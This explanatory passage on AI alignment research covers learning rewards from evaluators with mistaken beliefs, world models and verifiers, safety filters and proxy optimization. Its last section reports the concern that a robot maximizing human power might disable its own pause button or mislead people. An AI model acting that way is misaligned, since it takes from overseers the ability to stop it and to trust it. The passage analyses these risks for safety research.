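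Completeness is an all-or-nothing condition, so it can hold even when the evidence is very weak. Suppose the owner's strongest evidence of a breakage is a photograph that makes them 2 per cent sure something broke. The belief vector is (1, 0.02) and the score is 0.98, which is enough in theory to determine the weight. But if the owner's score is 0.02 too high or too low, the robot will estimate the weight at 0 or $-2$ respectively. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of the theory to future work.

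Two papers suggest how a robot could look for such gaps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each comparison or demonstration as a linear inequality on the weights, and measures ambiguity by the volume of weights that satisfy every inequality. Comparisons among the first three photographs don't constrain the breakage weight, so that volume would stay large. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it would vary if the person cared about it and if they didn't. When the result is unclear, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to a laptop, and collects new demonstrations that address it. The cleaning robot could ask about broken vases in the same way, but only if "vase broken" were already one of its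 features.

### A translation that only has to exist

Nobody can list all the features that a real person cares about, or say exactly what they believe about each. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can take the place of the true one. Suppose the robot has its own features, with true strengths $\hat\lambda$ and, for each observation, strengths $\hat\epsilon$ that are meant to capture what the person believes. The robot's model *covers* the person's if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the person's model allows. This is guaranteed if a single linear map $\Psi$ translates both parts:

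$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi\hat\epsilon(o) = \epsilon(o).$$

This is because the weights can include the translation $\Psi$. The person's value for an episode is $\langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi), R\rangle = \langle \hat\lambda(\xi), \Psi^{T}R\rangle$, and the same step works for the scores. So the weights $\Psi^T R$ on the robot's features give both the correct values and the correct scores. The robot can find suitable weights by fitting the scores, without finding $\Psi$ or learning which of its features mean "broken". If its model is also complete, any weights that fit the scores give the correct values.

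This relaxes one of the earlier requirements. Stating a goal in a model's terms normally requires having a translation, but here a linear one only needs to exist, because it can be learned from the feedback. But the translation must handle the person's mistaken beliefs as well as the truth.

A covering model may also need more feedback. Suppose the robot's features are "clean with a whole vase", "clean with a broken vase" and "dirty with a broken vase". The owner's "clean" is the sum of the first two, and "vase broken" is the sum of the last two, so a linear translation exists and the right weights are 1, 0 and $-1$. The four photographs were enough to determine the weights on the owner's own features, but they determine only the first two of the robot's three weights. A network with thousands of internal features could need thousands of suitably varied observations.

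### Using a network's internal features

Lang and Forré suggest taking the robot's features from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. The network's internal activity while processing the full record of an episode would serve as $\hat\lambda$. The activity of a version limited to the person's understanding of each observation would serve as $\hat\epsilon$. Developers would fit a linear function from $\hat\epsilon$ to the person's scores, then apply it to $\hat\lambda$ to reward the AI. In the terms of the previous section, the function is learned from a simulated person and then applied to the network's own representation of what is true.

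There is some evidence for the first half of this. Many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in the activity of language models, and *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break such activity into features people can interpret, use a linear map much like $\Psi$. The theory requires more than this evidence shows, because the map must be exact for everything the person values, including things the person can't recognize. The value also has to be a weighted sum of the features. If losing both vases of a pair is much more than twice as bad as losing one, "both broken" needs its own feature.

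Constructing $\hat\epsilon$ is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part. They have three ideas:

- In tasks where the observation simply lacks the information, use the same network and show it only what the person sees.
- Tell the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so.
- Use an earlier and less capable version of the network.

The first is the most convincing. If the broken pieces are outside the photograph, a network that receives only the photograph can't detect them either. The method is then ordinary learning from human feedback, except that the reward model is trained on what the evaluator saw instead of the full record. This would be easy to try, but it doesn't help when the evidence is visible and only an expert would understand it.

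An instruction to think like a person may change what a network writes without changing what it represents. Lang and Forré cite studies in which simple classifiers could sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's activity even when the model's output was false. The idea has some support, since they also cite a model that was trained to predict human choices and whose activity helped to predict human brain activity. But if the network still represents the hidden breakage while it imitates the owner, the belief vector for the third photograph is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), with a score of 1, and the method makes the same mistake as the learner that ignored beliefs. An earlier version of the network might not represent the breakage, but it could equally well fail to represent things that the owner notices, or represent other things that the owner misses.

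Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal, without experiments, and suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the researchers know. Even with a perfect $\hat\epsilon$, someone giving feedback must believe, at least once, that each kind of damage has occurred, unless prior knowledge fills the gap. The belief can be false. If a photograph wrongly convinces the owner that a vase is broken, the owner's feedback reveals the weight on breakage as well as it would after a real breakage.

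## Writing a human goal into a world model

Some proposals for safer AI require someone to state the human goal in the terms of the AI's world model, so that a computer can check plans against it. These proposals can work only if the world model is compatible with the goal. When a robot learns from feedback, nobody has to state its owner's goal this way.

### Proofs about a model

Testers can never be sure that they have tried the inputs that would cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore want developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee with three components:

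- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of the model's variables;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose the cleaning robot's specification requires a room to end up clean with probability at least 0.75. With the dirt-only model, a verifier can correctly prove that both methods comply, even though the fast method breaks half the vases. Nobody can write a specification against breakages until the model has a variable for vases. If an engineer then adds vases to the model but represents them as unbreakable, the verifier can validly prove that the fast method is harmless in that model.

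Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Their definition requires the model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. Suppose the specification limits the risk of a breakage to 0.05 per room, and the engineers know nothing about either method's risk. A cautious model allows any risk from 0 to 1, so the verifier approves neither method. Once trials show that the slow method's risk is below 0.01, the verifier can approve it. Ignorance about a variable in the specification therefore reduces the robot's usefulness but not its safety. But if nobody thought of vases and the specification covers only dirt, the definition doesn't require the model to include vases.

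Allowing for errors in the model doesn't close this gap. Small errors build up over a plan, as in the simulation lemma. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps holds in the real world with probability at least $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. But the dirt-only model makes no errors about dirt, so its proofs about dirt hold with probability 1.

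Formal verification was difficult in 2024 even for fairly simple programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to make theorem proving much easier, and it has, so the world model and the specification now look harder than the proofs. They suggest that a formal specification could handle concepts such as "harm" by including neural networks that have learned to link human concepts to physical states. If this learned translation is trained on people's judgments, it can fail in the same way as a reporter that learns to output what people would believe.

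Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Part of the reply is that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if it can, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The theorems about capable agents support this only for things the agent's plans depend on, and the cleaning robot's plans don't depend on vases.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic model for verification while they learn a predictive one, so they can detect and correct departures from the specification during use. This would help when the environment changes, but someone still has to choose what the specification covers.

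### Prediction without an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that doesn't act as an agent. It would help researchers, including those working on AI safety, and could serve as a guardrail against other developers' AI agents.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related approach that Bengio proposed in 2024, in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of many theories given the data, instead of settling on one. Suppose two theories fit the data so far. Under the first, which has probability 0.9, the fast method never breaks vases, while under the second it breaks half of them. A guardrail that used only the more probable theory would approve the fast method. A guardrail that averaged over both theories would estimate the risk to each vase at 0.05, and would block the method if the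 limit were 0.01.

A system with no goals of its own has no plan that could conflict with the owner's goal. If training produces such a system, that would remove the danger of a system that knows what people want but pursues something else. But the guardrail still has to predict the right thing. If none of its theories includes vases, or nobody can find the variable that means "broken", it can't block an action that would break a vase.

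### A hazard that the camera can't see

Even a clear specification is of little use if the robot's sensors can't detect when it applies. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy, partly because observation errors can lead to unsafe decisions. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72°C. The arm's ordinary controller left the pan on the heat, and a *safety filter* was supposed to take over and lift the pan before the wax overheated.

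The filter relied on a world model that had learned to compress camera images into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and to predict how actions change it. The researchers used 180 recorded lifts to train one model on ordinary video and another on both ordinary and thermal video. They used the thermal camera to label the unsafe moments. In 20 trials with each filter, the robot lifted the pan every time using the filter with thermal images and 15 per cent of the time using the filter with ordinary images.

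To measure how much an image $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$, Kim and colleagues estimated

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about safety that the image removes. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the encoded image, which gives a lower bound on this share. The estimate was 0.221 for ordinary images and 0.801 for thermal ones. The probe's accuracy, at 87 and 97 per cent, made the difference look much smaller. Most moments were safe, so the probe could score well while missing many of the unsafe ones. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, its accuracy was 63 and 98 per cent.

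They then trained a third model to predict thermal images as well as ordinary ones, using only ordinary images as input. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it acted earlier and less consistently than the filter with a thermal camera because the current temperature was still hard to tell from ordinary images. But the model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, whereas the model trained on ordinary video had wrongly predicted overheating after a lift. A sensor available only in the laboratory can thus make a model good enough for planning, which is consistent with what Cifuentes's theorem suggested about hidden states.

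In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill, but it couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

The researchers compensated by lowering the predicted risk at which the robot had to stop. They used 50 recorded spills to set this limit so that the robot would miss about 12 per cent of spills. The limit was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Each robot then spilled rice from 14 per cent of the full bottles. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only robot completed the movement 18 per cent of the time and the robot with touch 60 per cent. Extra caution made up for the missing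 information, and the researchers could add it only because they knew to record spills.

### What an omitted attribute can cost

If nobody thinks of a hazard, the damage depends on what the AI can gain by causing it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who values several attributes of the world. The person's utility $U$ and a cost $C$ both rise with each attribute. The cost must stay within a limit, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot maximizes a proxy for $U$ that rises with some attributes and omits the others.

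They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve one that its objective includes.

The following example adapts one from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*. An owner values cleanliness $x$ and the condition of the vases $y$ equally, so $U = x + y$. Each further unit of either costs twice as much as the one before, and the budget is

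$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The robot maximizes $x$ alone.

| Outcome | Cleanliness | Condition of vases | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the owner | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Robot's choice, minimum condition 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Robot's choice, minimum condition −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The robot lets the vases deteriorate from 0 to −10 even though this gains only 0.07 units of cleanliness. With a minimum of 0, the owner may benefit, depending on where the attributes start. The robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3.

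The loss can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also requires *compactness*. Roughly, this means that for any level of utility, a large enough change to the world either exceeds the budget or takes the person's utility below that level.

Neth considers compactness both too weak and too strong to explain harmful proxies. It is too weak because it doesn't imply any loss when the minimum is high, as in the case that starts at 2. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If the owner's utility ranged only from 0 to 1 and ranked all states as before, compactness would fail, but the robot would still reduce the number of vases to its minimum.

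The assumption about resources may be the least realistic for simple robots. The cleaning robot's fast method breaks half the vases, but the robot gains nothing by smashing the rest. A more capable robot that could sell the vases to buy a better vacuum cleaner would have a reason to get rid of them all. Omissions can therefore do more harm as an agent finds more ways to exchange one thing for another.

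Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also connect the danger to competence. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over, while a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. They give conditions under which a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

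Listing every attribute doesn't remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything a person values but make the wrong trade-offs. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes are bounded, the paper proves that some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome worth at most $\eta$ to the person exactly when some efficient state is worth at most $\eta$ to them. In the example with a minimum of 0, a robot that gave vases a twentieth of the weight of cleanliness would end up in the same state as one that ignored them. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such proxies.

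A small reward in the wrong place can do similar damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example in which an agent earns a twentieth of the final reward for an intermediate step. This is enough to make the agent stay at that step permanently, because a very long wait follows each visit to the final goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person could regularly revise the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. Revision works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't waste resources. Combining the remedies makes the process converge to the best state for the person. But a robot can deliberately hold the condition of the vases constant only if its model includes that condition, and the owner can revise the proxy only after noticing what is missing.

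### Searching the model for a person's goal

If people can't list everything they value, a program might be able to find their values in the AI's world model, since a model that predicts people well probably contains information about their aims. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, starts with a model that learns only to predict observations. One program finds a chosen person, the operator, in the model and estimates the operator's policy. Another infers the operator's utility function from that policy. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted results score highly. The utility function applies directly to the model's latent states, so nobody has to translate it by hand.

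The inference favours utility functions that are simple and that make the operator look competent:

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr[\text{a random policy does at least as well as the operator's, judged by } U]},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Suppose the owner uses the slow method in ten rooms with a vase and the fast method in ten rooms without one. Judged by clean rooms and whole vases, only one in about a million random choices of methods does as well. Judged by clean rooms alone, 59 per cent do. The goal that includes vases therefore wins unless its description is more than 19 bits longer.

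The formula also counts against the exact opposite of the owner's goal, because every random policy achieves that opposite goal at least as well as the owner does. Simplicity alone can't do this, so the formula relies on the normative assumption that the owner is competent. It would therefore still infer the wrong goal for the owner who believes that vases never break, unless the model also predicted that the owner would switch methods after seeing a vase break.

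*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a search could succeed. Many parts of an advanced AI would have to use the same concepts, so its world model would probably store them in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could read the whole model, then discard the AI's own goals and train a new planner on the model. The evidence for a unified model is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome.

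The main objection is that nobody may be able to carry out the search. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that it was unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network's world model. A search for competent agents might also find chess programs or thermometers, whose goals are simpler than a person's. If the model's ontology differs greatly from the human one, a preference for simplicity could favour strange goals. A more basic difficulty is that the dirt-only model doesn't contain the owner.

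### Keeping people's options open

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid inferring what anyone wants. Their robot tries to preserve and increase people's power to bring about whatever they might want. For each possible goal $g$, it estimates the probability $V(s,g)$ that a person could achieve that goal from state $s$, given the person's knowledge and limitations. The person's power in bits is

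$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Setting $\zeta$ above 1 makes reliable options count for more than gambles.

Suppose an owner can choose whether a room is clean or dirty and whether its vase is whole or broken. That makes four outcomes, or 2 bits of power. Once the vase breaks, only two outcomes remain, or 1 bit. A robot that values the owner's power therefore has a reason to protect the vase, even if it doesn't know whether the owner likes it. When several people are involved, the robot gives more weight to those with little power. It won't take away one person's last choice between two options to benefit someone who already has such a choice.

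Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This approach needs less shared vocabulary than most. The robot must recognize people and have some model of their habits, social norms and expectations of one another, but it needs no word for anything they value. Like other general-purpose safety measures, it still needs a model with the right distinctions. For example, the dirt-only model would register no loss of power when a vase breaks. The measure also doesn't rank options by importance, so if the model distinguishes two arrangements of dust, the choice between them counts as much as the choice to keep an heirloom.

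A more serious objection is that increasing people's power, by this measure, can conflict with their control over the robot. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot that considers itself very helpful might disable its own pause button, because people can achieve less while it is paused. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if that helped them reach more goals. To reduce the risk that the robot sacrifices some aspect of power that the formula omits, Heitzig and Potham have it favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. That doesn't guarantee a working pause button. An owner who always wants to be able to stop the robot would have to give that option special weight, which means writing at least one human goal into the model.
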